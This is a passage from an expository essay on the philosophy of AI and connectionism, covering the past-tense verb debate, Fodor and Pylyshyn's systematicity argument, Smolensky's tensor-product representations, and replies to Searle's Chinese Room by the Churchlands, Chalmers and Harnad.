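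Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights, and the network got all four test facts right the first time and three the second. The test was very small, but guessing would seldom pick the right person out of 24. Simple associations between people would have done worse than guessing, because the training facts had paired each person in the test questions with others but never with the right answer.

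The six hidden units for people show how the network did it. One distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with a medium activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these features appeared in the input. No unit encoded sex, since the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman). Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person had almost the same pattern as the corresponding Italian, and what the network learned about one family helped it with the other.

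"Generation" is the researcher's description of what a unit does. Hinton preferred to say only which people a unit is active for, which avoids "awkward questions" about whether the network understands what "old" means. Because the two trees have the same shape, exchanging the English and Italian names throughout would leave all 104 facts true. The facts are therefore as neutral between the two families as Hofstadter's hyphens are between addition and subtraction. (Searle's critics took up the question of whether such patterns have any meaning of their own in the early 1990s.)

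The network also had one pattern for Colin as the person in the question and a separate output unit for Colin as the answer. Hinton wrote that if the same person has a different representation in each role, it is unclear how one would know that the John in "John hit Mary" has anything to do with the John in "Mary divorced John". He suggested translating both representations into one standard pattern, but this network could not do this.

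### Walked, went and goed

The first major dispute was about English verbs. Young children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed" or "wented", and later return to "went". They also say "ricked" when given the invented verb "rick". Linguists took this as good evidence that a child has learned a rule for adding -ed and at first applies it too widely.

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland proposed in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* that a network could behave as if it followed a rule without containing that rule. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern results from balls of wax pressing against one another. A rule can describe the pattern, but the wax doesn't contain the rule.

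Their network had no hidden units and learned by a method older than backpropagation. When an output unit was wrongly off, the method raised the weights from all the active input units by a small fixed amount, and when the unit was wrongly on, the method lowered them. The University of Edinburgh's *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012) reports that the network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with 211,600 connections between them. Each unit stood for three neighbouring sound features, such as "stop, high vowel, stop", which fits the word "pit".

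Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. After 84,000 training trials, it did well on almost all 420. They also tested it on 86 verbs not used in training. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, it produced the right past tense for three quarters of the regular ones and gave most of the irregular ones a regular ending, as in "digged" and "catched". During training, it had also gone from producing "gave" to producing "gived", as children do.

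Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, examined the model at length in 1988. They praised it for making precise predictions, and then argued that most of these were wrong. Some of their main objections were the following:

- **Words it cannot represent.** An Australian language, Oykangand, has the words "algal" and "algalgal". Breaking either into overlapping threes gives the same set (the start with "al", "alg", "lga", "gal", and "al" with the end), so the network cannot tell them apart.
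- **Words that sound alike.** One *rings* a bell and *rang* it, *wrings* a cloth and *wrung* it, and *rings* a city with troops and *ringed* it. A network that receives only the sound of a verb cannot give it three past tenses.
- **Strange mistakes.** For "mail" the network produced "membled".
- **Impossible rules.** The network could easily learn to form a past tense by reversing the sounds of a verb, which no human language does.
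- **The shift to "gived".** This followed the sudden arrival of hundreds of mostly regular verbs. Pinker and Prince found no such change in children's vocabulary at the age when they start making these errors.

The last objection is serious, because the childlike sequence of stages was the model's most striking result and the order of the training examples caused it. The first three are less damaging to connectionism in general. A network with a better code for sounds and some information about meaning could distinguish "ring" from "wring", and later networks did much better on new verbs. Pinker and Prince traced many of the faults to the connectionist architecture, but one model without hidden units is weak evidence about networks in general.

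The dispute continued for decades. Pinker came to hold that speakers use a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory for irregular ones. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, point out that if this were so, children should start using regular endings suddenly and then apply them to all verbs alike, while a network predicts that they start gradually and that a verb's sound and meaning have some influence. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after 25 years and could not say who had won, though they noted that language researchers had become much more interested in statistical patterns.

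### Smolensky's lower level

One can accept that the brain contains networks and still deny that they have any bearing on the theory of thinking. Pinker and Prince distinguished three views of how networks relate to symbolic rules. "Implementational" connectionists treat networks as the hardware that carries out the rules. "Eliminative" connectionists expect networks to replace the rules, which would survive at most as rough summaries. In the "revisionist" view, symbols remain, but research on networks changes what scientists think the symbols and operations are.

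Paul Smolensky, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, accepted that people sometimes follow rules consciously, as a beginner in physics does when working through a textbook problem. But he attributed most of what people do, such as perceiving, speaking and making expert judgements, to an "intuitive processor", which he took to be a connectionist network. In this processor, a concept such as *coffee* has a distributed representation, and individual units stand for finer features that may have no everyday name. One such feature from the past-tense model was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

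Smolensky's *subsymbolic hypothesis* is that complete, formal and precise laws of this processor generally exist only at the level of the units, and that laws about concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. He compared the two levels to quantum and Newtonian physics. Newton's laws are good enough for billiard balls, but particles do not follow them. Likewise, a rule such as "add -ed" would describe much of what a speaker does, even though the speaker's brain does not carry out that rule.

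Smolensky wrote that it was "far from clear" whether networks had enough computing power for high-level thinking, and he estimated that a substantial test of the approach was at least a decade away.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn published their attack in the same year. They agreed that connectionist models have representations, but objected that these representations have the wrong kind of parts. A machine with a tape could write "A" whenever it finds "A & B" on the tape. A network might do the same job with a node labelled "A & B" that turns on another node labelled "A". The expression on the tape contains the symbol "A", but in the first node only the label contains it, and the label has no effect on the network.

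Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. It is also *productive*, since there is no limit, apart from time and memory, to the number of different thoughts a person can have.
2. Structured symbols explain both facts. The two thoughts about John and Mary consist of the same parts in different positions, and a few rules for combining parts yield any number of wholes.
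3. If a network's representations lack such structure, nothing about the network makes the ability to have one thought bring the other with it. Connectionism then leaves systematicity unexplained.
4. If the representations have this structure, and the network's processes respond to it, the network is an implementation of a classical system.
5. So connectionism is either inadequate as a theory of thinking or no rival to the classical theory.

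Fodor and Pylyshyn relied mainly on systematicity, because connectionists were willing to deny productivity. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which a dog chased a cat that had eaten a rat. The rhyme also has clauses inside clauses, so they argued that the difficulty must come from the load on memory. Still, they preferred an argument that did not depend on endless sentences.

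Fodor and Pylyshyn compare unsystematic knowledge to a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the translation of "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn are prepared to bet that most animals' abilities are systematic too, so that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. They make a similar claim about reasoning, that anyone who infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store".

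Distributed representation does not help by itself, since spreading a pattern over many units does not give it meaningful parts of the right kind. Suppose the thought that John loves Mary is the set of features {John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient}. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally is then {John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates, Sally-as-patient}, but the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same features. One could add more specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, but then the network would need about as many features as there are sentences. And since John-as-agent and John-as-patient are separate features, a network could have one and lack the other, a difficulty Hinton had noticed in his own scheme.

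Fodor and Pylyshyn also objected to Smolensky's idea that concepts vary with context. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference depends on "slower" meaning the same thing each time. They saw no way to make it reliable if the meanings were only similar.

A connectionist could build only networks that can have both thoughts or neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this would reproduce systematicity without explaining it, because the connectionist would still have to say how nature produces only systematic minds.

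### What is wrong with mere implementation

Connectionists could hardly deny that networks can implement symbol systems. McCulloch and Pitts had built theirs out of logic gates, and Fodor and Pylyshyn quote Rumelhart and McClelland saying that one can make a network carry out the operations of a Turing machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as implementations, but this role was a problem for connectionists because facts about an implementation do not normally belong to the theory of what it implements. A word processor works the same way on two makes of chip, and anyone who wants to know why it italicized a word should look at the program. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that quantum mechanics also implements the mind, and nobody thinks it competes with psychology.

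This is the harder side of the dilemma for connectionists, because it turns their success into a classical one. If someone builds a network that handles "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" equally well, a classical theorist can say that the network must contain structured symbols. Smolensky himself wrote that it would be "a genuine defeat" for the research he and others were doing if exact symbolic laws held at the level of concepts. He therefore needed a network that was sensitive to structure but did not get its structure from classical symbols.

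Even if the classical account is right, "merely" is too strong. Psychologists want to explain how a network learns, how fast it works and which mistakes it makes when damaged. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that these are questions about the hardware, but the split between program and hardware is itself a hypothesis about the mind. On the revisionist position, the mind still uses symbols, but the split is not so clean.

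### John, Mary and four numbers

Smolensky's answer, which he developed in several papers between 1987 and 1990, was a way of building structure out of patterns of activity. He assigned one vector, or list of numbers, to each *filler*, such as John, and another to each *role*, such as the one who loves. To put a filler in a role, one multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. This operation is the *tensor product*, written ⊗. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these products:

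s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take John to be (1, 2) and Mary to be (3, 1). The role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). For "John loves Mary", the calculation is

```
John ⊗ lover      Mary ⊗ beloved      John loves Mary
 0.6   0.8          2.4  -1.8            3.0  -1.0
 1.2   1.6     +    0.8  -0.6      =     2.0   1.0
```

Four units with activations 3, −1, 2 and 1 can hold the result. To identify the lover, one multiplies each row by the lover vector, entry by entry, and adds the products. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for John. Using the beloved vector in the same way gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary.

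This works because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Multiplying by the lover vector therefore returns that role's filler unchanged and cancels the other. "Mary loves John" uses the same fillers and roles but yields 2.6, 1.8, 2.2 and −0.4, so the network can distinguish the two thoughts. A network that can multiply any filler by any role and add the results can represent both.

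The method can also represent sentences inside sentences, but the representation grows with each level. In "Bill knows that John loves Mary", the four numbers for John and Mary become the filler of a new role. Multiplying them by the two numbers for that role gives eight, and every further level doubles the total. Other researchers later found ways to compress the result to a fixed size, but fillers could then be recovered only approximately.

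### Parts that are recoverable but not present

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. They defined a classical part strictly, so that one expression is part of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. Nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". But when Smolensky's four units have the activations 3, −1, 2 and 1, no units have John's pattern, (1, 2). One can calculate that pattern from the four numbers, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something has to be present in the system to have effects there. Since only the whole pattern is present, they concluded that John's pattern can't explain what the network does next.

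Fodor and McLaughlin also repeated the earlier demand for a mechanism that would explain why a mind must be systematic. Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic, but nothing in the idea of a connectionist network requires one that represents "John loves Mary" to represent "Mary loves John" as well.

In the same year, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the first of these complaints defines structure too narrowly. Written sentences are *concatenative* because we make them by putting their parts side by side. A representation can also be *functionally* compositional, which requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole.

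His example was Kurt Gödel's method of coding formulas as numbers. If John is 1, loves is 2 and Mary is 3, and these codes are used in word order as powers of the first three prime numbers, "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250 and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. Neither number contains the words' codes side by side, but one can recover them by counting how many times the number can be divided by 2, by 3 and by 5.

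Van Gelder's distinction is a good answer to the view that a representation without literal parts has no structure, but it does not fully answer the point about causes. A computer can store a number such as 2,250 without ever treating it as a product of primes. In Smolensky's network, John's contribution affects later units if the connections to them multiply by the lover vector, or do something equivalent. But the pattern (1, 2) may then appear in those units, and Fodor and McLaughlin could say that the network has unpacked a symbol to use it.

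### Turning actives into passives

David Chalmers therefore tested whether a network could use a sentence's structure without unpacking the sentence first. In an experiment published in 1990, he combined five names and five verbs into 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 matching passives, such as "Michael is loved by John". One network, of a type Jordan Pollack had invented, learned to compress each sentence into the activations of 13 units and to expand it again. A second network then had to turn the compressed form of an active sentence into the compressed form of its passive.

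Chalmers trained the second network on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50, and it got all of them right. However, he had already trained the compressing network on the test sentences. In a stricter version, he trained the compressing network on only 40 sentences of each kind, and about two thirds of the new sentences came out correctly. He attributed the errors mainly to the compression.

A classical program would find the subject, the verb and the object, and write them in a new order. Chalmers's second network converted one set of 13 numbers into the other without extracting a name. Its success counts against the fourth step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, which assumes that a process can respond to structure only by operating on classical parts.

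Chalmers's experiment was tiny and covered a single grammatical change. It also did not meet Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that systematicity be necessary, since the same network could have learned something quite unsystematic with other training. In 1994 the computer scientist Robert Hadley pointed out that in most experiments of this kind, the training sentences had already used every word in every position. A child who learns a new name from "This is Wug" can use it straight away as a subject or an object, and Hadley thought that a network should have to pass the same test. Researchers have since tried much larger networks on harder tests of recombination.

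### Are classical minds bound to be systematic?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued in the later 1990s that the classical account does not meet this demand either. Consider a small grammar:

```
Sentence → Subject loves Object
Subject  → John
Object   → Mary
```

A grammar can produce structured sentences that literally contain their parts and that a machine can process by their form, yet still produce "John loves Mary" and never "Mary loves John". A system of structured symbols is systematic only if its rules also let the same names fill both positions.

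Fodor and Pylyshyn make this assumption when they explain systematicity in English by supposing that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that any noun phrase can go on either side of "loves". That is true of English, but it is an extra fact about the grammar. A classical theorist is no more entitled to stipulate that mental grammars work this way than a connectionist is to stipulate that networks able to think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John", and vice versa. Both must explain why evolution or learning produces systematic minds.

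The classical account keeps an advantage, though a smaller one than its defenders claimed. A grammar with a single class of names is simpler than one with separate lists for subjects and objects, so a designer or learner who uses structured symbols tends to end up with systematic thought. In a network with one unit for each thought, systematicity would be a coincidence. Smolensky's scheme is closer to the grammar, because both would need extra restrictions to prevent Mary from being represented as the lover.

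It is also uncertain how much systematicity there is to explain. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are, and that idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions. They offered no experiments to support their bet that animal thought is systematic. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1991 that some animals can plausibly think that a lion wants to eat them, but that there is no reason to suppose they can think of wanting to eat the lion.

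Experiments suggest that how well people reason about a rule depends on its content as well as its logical form. In a well-known puzzle, people see four cards and pick the ones they must turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, but few people make it. Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that nearly three quarters of their students succeeded when the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over nineteen. The two rules have the same logical form, so on Fodor and Pylyshyn's view people should be able to handle both in much the same way. A classical theorist can answer that people have the general ability but the abstract version confuses them. Connectionists can then ask for similar allowances for gaps in their networks' abilities.

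## 1990 to 1993: whether neural networks escape the Chinese Room

Searle aimed the Chinese Room at programs like SAM, but the patterns of activity inside a trained network look nothing like the symbols that the man in the room shuffles. In January 1990, *Scientific American* printed two articles on whether this difference matters. In one, Searle argued that it does not. In the other, *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but denied that Searle's argument shows this or applies to networks.

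### The luminous room

The Churchlands, a married couple who both taught philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, concentrate on Searle's Axiom 3, that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. They say that it carries 90 per cent of the weight of his conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the axiom too. The story of the room is supposed to support it. To show that such a story cannot do this, they invent a matching argument against James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

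1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. Light is essentially luminous.
3. Forces alone cannot make anything luminous.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

A thought experiment supports the third step. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a bar magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so there should be light. The man sees none and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic.

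He is wrong because he moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly. At one stroke a second, the waves are about 300,000 kilometres long, and no eye responds to them. Maxwell could have said, correctly, that the room was full of a very feeble kind of light, but in the 1860s people would have laughed at him. The Churchlands think that Searle's readers are in the same position as Maxwell's audience, because they know too little about what meaning is for the Chinese Room's apparent lack of it to count as evidence.

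Searle replies that the two cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that physicists could investigate, whereas ones and zeros, considered purely as symbols, do nothing except bring about the next step of the program, so there is nothing left to discover about them.

This reply again overlooks the pattern of causes that different machines share when they run the same program. It is not obvious that people in 1990 already knew everything such a pattern can do. But Maxwell had calculated the speed of his waves from electrical measurements, and it matched the speed of light. Nobody had a comparable result linking syntax to meaning. The luminous room shows that Searle's story cannot prove Axiom 3, but it gives no reason to think the axiom is false.

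### A million signals at once

The Churchlands had their own doubts about classical programs because the programs performed badly. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet programs that recognised objects took far longer than an animal does. The Churchlands blamed the design, since a desktop computer of the time handled 8, 16 or 32 elements at once, while the retina sends almost a million signals simultaneously to the next stage of the visual system. If every unit in a network has its own hardware, a layer of a hundred million units takes no longer than a layer of four. Losing a few connections also makes little difference to the result.

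Such a network turns one list of activations into another. Manipulating symbols by rules is at most a skill it might learn, so the Churchlands hold that Searle's argument would not apply to it even if the argument were sound.

Speed and resistance to damage are good reasons for an engineer to prefer networks, but they have no obvious bearing on meaning. Chalmers also rejects the idea that Searle's argument doesn't apply to networks. The word "symbol" can mean anything that a program operates on, or it can mean something that stands for a thing. Searle's argument concerns symbols in the first, broader sense, which includes the numbers in a network. Nearly all connectionist models were programs running on ordinary computers.

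### The Chinese gym

Searle relies on the fact that a serial machine can compute, one step at a time, any function that a parallel machine can compute. The man in the room could therefore work through a network's calculations by hand. He would still not understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the network would not understand it either.

Searle illustrates the parallel version with a gym full of men who speak only English. Each does the work of a unit or a connection, and together they produce correct answers to Chinese questions. Copeland adds that the men could pass one another green tokens for excitation and red ones for inhibition, following lists of how many each man should get. During training, they would change the lists as a trainer shouted instructions. None of them would learn any Chinese, and Searle says the gym as a whole would have no way to learn what the words mean.

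The Churchlands answer that no neuron understands English either, though whole brains do. They also calculate that a gym copying a human brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and about a thousand connections for each, would need some 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. If someone built such a gym and gave it proper inputs, the Churchlands would expect it to think.

Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, agrees with Searle that the Chinese gym understands nothing, but Law's reason is that the gym has no contact with anything its words refer to. Law thinks Searle's argument would fail if the gym's only inputs came from sensors and its only outputs went to devices that act on the world.

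Copeland finds two faulty steps in the argument from the gym. The first, from the men to the gym, repeats the mistake about Bill the cleaner and his company. The second is from the gym to the network it simulates. Searle himself insists that a simulation can lack what the original has, since a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. So he cannot conclude that a network lacks understanding just because a simulation of it does.

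A defender of Searle could object that, according to strong AI, an exact simulation of a computation is the same computation. Copeland accepts that an *exact* simulation would have to understand if the original did, but he denies that people with tokens could exactly simulate a network with perhaps 10¹⁵ connections. If we stipulate that they do, the gym becomes so unlike any real gym that nobody should trust an intuition about what it could understand.

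A serial machine can reproduce a parallel network's computation step by step. If computation is enough for understanding, the serial copy must understand Chinese whenever the network does, so parallel hardware cannot make the difference. The copy has to reproduce the network's steps, because a huge list of questions and answers might compute the same function without doing anything similar. But the equivalence of serial and parallel machines does not show that the serial copy fails to understand. To show that, Searle still has to argue from the man's ignorance to the ignorance of the whole system, as he had to in 1980.

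### Rules below the level of meaning

A better defence of networks would identify a difference from classical programs that remains when an ordinary computer simulates the networks. Chalmers offered one in 1992, based on a distinction between a *computational token*, an item that the rules operate on, and a *representation*, an item that stands for something. In a classical program, the same item is both. For example, a program in Lisp, a language popular in AI research, might contain the expression `(IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT)`. The program moves `ELEPHANT` around as a single item, which is also supposed to stand for elephants. In most connectionist networks, the items that the rules operate on are different from the items that stand for things.

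| System | What the rules operate on | What stands for elephants |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp program | the token `ELEPHANT` | the token `ELEPHANT` |
| Network with one unit for each concept | single units | a single unit |
| Network with distributed representations | single units | a pattern over many units |
| The same distributed network, simulated on an ordinary computer | numbers for single units | a pattern of many such numbers |

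Chalmers calls a system *subsymbolic* if its rules operate below the level of its representations. Both distributed networks in the table are subsymbolic, whatever hardware they run on. The network with one unit for each concept is not, and neither is the Lisp program.

He thinks the Chinese Room is persuasive because tokens are empty. The programmer could have typed `APPLE` instead of `ELEPHANT` throughout, just as `G47` could have replaced `block` in SHRDLU. The computer stores the token as a string of bits, but those bits always move together and any other string would do, so they matter no more than the letters in "chair". It is hard to see how manipulating such a token could give it meaning.

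A single unit in a distributed network also has no meaning, but it was never supposed to have one. If the man in the room ran such a network by hand, he would multiply numbers such as 0.37 by other numbers without knowing what 0.37 stood for. He would not be missing anything, because a single activation does not stand for anything.

Unlike the label `ELEPHANT`, the network's pattern for elephants reflects something about elephants. Each unit in the pattern has its own effect on what happens next. If the patterns for elephants and dogs were exchanged, the network would stop working properly, and adjusting the weights to compensate would disturb its other representations. Training also tends to give similar things similar patterns, as it did in Hinton's family-tree network.

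Chalmers expects Searle to object that the patterns still result from manipulating tokens by rules, and that syntax is *never* sufficient for semantics. Chalmers answers that this principle is false as stated, because a brain has thoughts even though it follows the laws of physics and its neurons fire without regard to meaning. He suggests a narrower principle, that manipulating atomic tokens never gives *those tokens* a meaning. This covers the Chinese characters and the Lisp program but not the patterns in a network or a brain.

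The brain is a less decisive counterexample than Chalmers suggests. Searle attributes the brain's thoughts to its biochemistry rather than to any formal pattern, so he can consistently say that physics is enough for meaning but syntax is not. The brain is a counterexample to his view only if one assumes that the pattern matters and the chemistry doesn't. Still, Chalmers's narrower principle captures most of what people find convincing in the Chinese Room, and Searle needs another argument for the broader one.

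All of this concerns narrow, internal content, the kind that a brain in a vat would still have. Chalmers has removed one reason for denying that networks have such content, but has not shown that they have any. He admits that it is a mystery how meaning could emerge from lower-level rules, but adds that the same is true of brains.

It is also unclear what the content would be. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, does not change what the network does. It does change the list of numbers that makes up the pattern for elephants, so no particular list belongs to elephants. The patterns still resemble one another in the same ways and have the same effects. In Hinton's network, these relations fitted the Italians and the English equally well. A larger network would rule out more readings, but perhaps still leave more than one.

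If meaning depends on such relations, a classical program might have it too. Chalmers considers this the most promising reply for the symbolic side, with `ELEPHANT` getting its meaning from its *conceptual role*, the way it interacts with all the other tokens. He objects that the meaning would then seem to belong to the pattern of interactions and not to the token, so Newell and Simon would have to revise their hypothesis. He may be right, but a classical program with this kind of meaning would differ less from a network than his argument at first suggests.

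### A dictionary in one language

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks how a system's symbols could have meaning that does not come from an outside interpreter. He imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The entry for "zebra" gives the characters for "striped horse", and the entry for "horse" gives more characters, so the learner can relate symbols to other symbols but never to an animal.

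For someone who already speaks another language, this would be very hard but perhaps possible. Codebreakers have done something like it, with the help of word frequencies and a good idea of what people write about. For someone with no first language, Harnad thinks it would be impossible, and he says that adding the whole of Chinese literature would not help. He believes that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces this second task. (Philosophers later raised a "vector grounding problem" of the same kind about language models.)

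Fodor had replied to Searle that a computer's symbols could get their meaning from the right causal connections to the world. Harnad objects that this makes the hardest part of the problem sound like plugging in a camera. A system also has to pick out the horses from everything else that the camera shows. He sketches a design that would do this in four steps:

1. The senses produce an *icon* of each object, which is a copy of the shape that it casts on the retina. By laying one icon over another, the system can judge how alike two animals look.
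2. Icons are not enough for naming things, because those of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. A network therefore receives icons together with the correct names, and adjusts its weights until it responds to the features that set horses apart.
3. The system attaches the symbol "horse" to whatever this network detects, and the symbol "stripes" to what another detects.
4. Rules combine the symbols into descriptions, such as "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this description to recognise one.

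Harnad accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that networks lack the structure of language, so he uses them only to connect names to things. He says that an icon of a horse does not mean a horse, any more than the image in a camera does. Even a name that reliably goes with horses is only a response until it can be combined with other names into statements. In this design, the rules depend on more than the arbitrary shapes of the symbols, because each basic symbol is connected to a detector for the things it names.

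The scheme depends on all horses sharing features that the senses can detect. Many philosophers doubt this. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that it is hard to name anything common to all games. Harnad replies that people do sort things correctly, so there must be some basis for their sorting, and that introspection is a poor way to find it. *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, a later test of the design, used networks that learned to name small images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then passed the grounding of these names on to higher-level categories. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the four shapes are much simpler categories than horses, and games are harder still.

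Even a perfect detector would not settle what a word refers to. A detector trained on water would also respond to Putnam's XYZ. Harnad discusses a similar case, in which people first apply the word "gold" to fool's gold and later correct themselves. He holds that the rough early features are enough for people to start using the word. That is plausible, but then something besides those features must have made the word refer to gold from the start.

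### Why the man has to look

Harnad (1993), in *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets*, does not think that a network escapes Searle's argument just by being a network. He imagines three rooms that answer Chinese questions equally well. One contains a real parallel network, one a computer simulating it, and one Searle doing the same simulation by hand. Searle understands no Chinese, and Harnad infers that neither the computer nor the network does, unless someone can show that parallelism is essential to thinking. Copeland would object to this inference from the man to the system, but Harnad considers it safe because Searle carries out the entire simulation himself. He rejects the Chinese gym because nobody in it is the whole system, so nobody can report that the system does not understand.

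He thinks sensors are different. A *transducer* turns one form of energy into another, as the retina turns light into nerve signals. A program can calculate what a transducer would do, but it cannot turn real light into anything. A system therefore cannot transduce merely by running the right program.

Harnad had already proposed replacing Turing's typed conversation with a *Total Turing Test*, which he discusses in *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989). To pass it, a robot must recognise and handle objects, as well as talk about them, just as a person does. If such a robot is looking at a statue of the Buddha, Searle can show that it does not really see the statue only by doing everything the robot does and reporting that he sees nothing. If he works only with the signals from the robot's camera, he is doing just part of its job, so his report proves nothing about the whole robot. To do the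 camera's job as well, he has to look at the statue, so he sees it.

Harnad's answer works well against the version of the room that Searle put inside a robot's head in 1980, because there Searle received symbols that a camera had already produced. In *The Ubiquity of Computation*, Dietrich denies that transduction is special enough to block Searle's argument, although he thinks the argument fails anyway. Harnad's answer is also limited, because a system can escape the Chinese Room argument without understanding anything. A toaster escapes it, since a man cannot toast bread by following rules, but nobody takes this as a sign that toasters understand.

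### Searle's trilemma

*The Failures of Computationalism* (Searle, 1993) makes a similar complaint. Searle suggests that Harnad chose transduction only because it avoids the Chinese Room, without any evidence from neuroscience that it produces thought. A robot that passed the Total Turing Test would behave like a person but might work quite differently inside. Searle also says that the new word "grounding" is unnecessary if it means the same as content, and irrelevant if it does not.

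He then offers a *trilemma*, a choice of three unwelcome options, to anyone who thinks that a network could have a mind:

- If its computations define the network, the Chinese Room applies to it.
- If its formal organisation defines it, whatever it is made of, the Chinese gym applies.
- If physical features such as voltages define it, the claim is no longer about computation, and only neurobiology can settle it.

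To support the second point, Searle describes how cocaine stops receptors in the brain from reabsorbing norepinephrine, a chemical messenger. In the gym, boys could play the norepinephrine molecules and wicked witches the cocaine, pushing the boys away from the desks that serve as receptors. Searle thinks it absurd to say that the gym would then feel high.

Harnad replies, in a response printed with Searle's article, that networks model what neurons do, not how drugs affect them, and that the gym is "just a caricature". He is right that the witches prove little, since they make the scene ridiculous without showing that it is impossible. The first two options also depend on the inferences that Copeland had criticised. The third is hardly an objection to networks, since it leaves open whether some physical network could think, as Searle says.

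Searle also thinks that brains can have properties their neurons lack, while running programs cannot have properties their parts lack. His reason is that neurons *cause* consciousness, as water molecules cause water to be liquid, whereas strong AI says that the right program simply *is* a mind. The luminous room is a good answer to this because electromagnetic waves of the right frequency are light, rather than a cause of it, even though no single position of the magnet is luminous.

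Harnad concedes to Searle that only conscious thoughts have original meaning. A grounded robot's states would fit their interpretation in everything the robot did, but he leaves open whether their meaning would be original or only a stronger kind of derived meaning. He thinks no experiment could settle the question.

### Structure and contact

Harnad's and Law's replies require contact with the world, because nothing would connect a sealed system's symbols to things such as horses. Chalmers's reply requires only the right internal structure, as does the Churchlands' claim that a vast copy of a brain would probably think if it received suitable inputs. Copeland's objections depend on neither, since he criticises Searle's reasoning without saying that any machine understands.

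Chalmers sees no conflict between the two projects. Contact with the world might explain what a pattern refers to, and internal structure might explain its narrow content. A system can have much of one and very little of the other. A thermostat is reliably connected to the temperature of a room but has almost no internal structure. Hinton's network had learned the structure of two families without any contact with their members.

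## From 1988: whether physics settles what a system computes

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer really follows a program, and asked only whether this could give its symbols meaning. He later decided that he had granted too much. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argues that nothing in a machine's physics makes it a computer.

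### Zeros, ones and voltages

A computer physically contains voltages rather than zeros and ones, and engineers decide which voltage counts as 1. They could also build the machine from water pipes or, in an example Searle takes from Block, from cats that pull gates open by straining at their leashes.

Functionalists welcome this flexibility, but Searle thinks it should worry them. Carburettors can be brass or steel, but every carburettor must produce a certain physical effect, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0 and 1. Searle concludes that a thing is a symbol only relative to someone who uses it as one, so being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. He compares symbols to chairs. Explorers might find chair-shaped objects, but those objects would not function as chairs until someone regarded or used them as chairs.

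If Searle is right, no experiment could reveal that the brain is a computer. He says the claim has no clear sense, not that it is false. An ordinary computer has a user who treats its voltages as symbols, but a brain has no user unless we bring back the inner reader that computers had seemed to make unnecessary.

He had earlier concluded that symbols do not determine what they mean, and he now argued that physics does not determine whether there are any symbols. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) also distinguishes these two claims. A reply to one may not answer the other. For example, attaching a camera to a computer might give its symbols something to refer to, but it would not explain what made them symbols.

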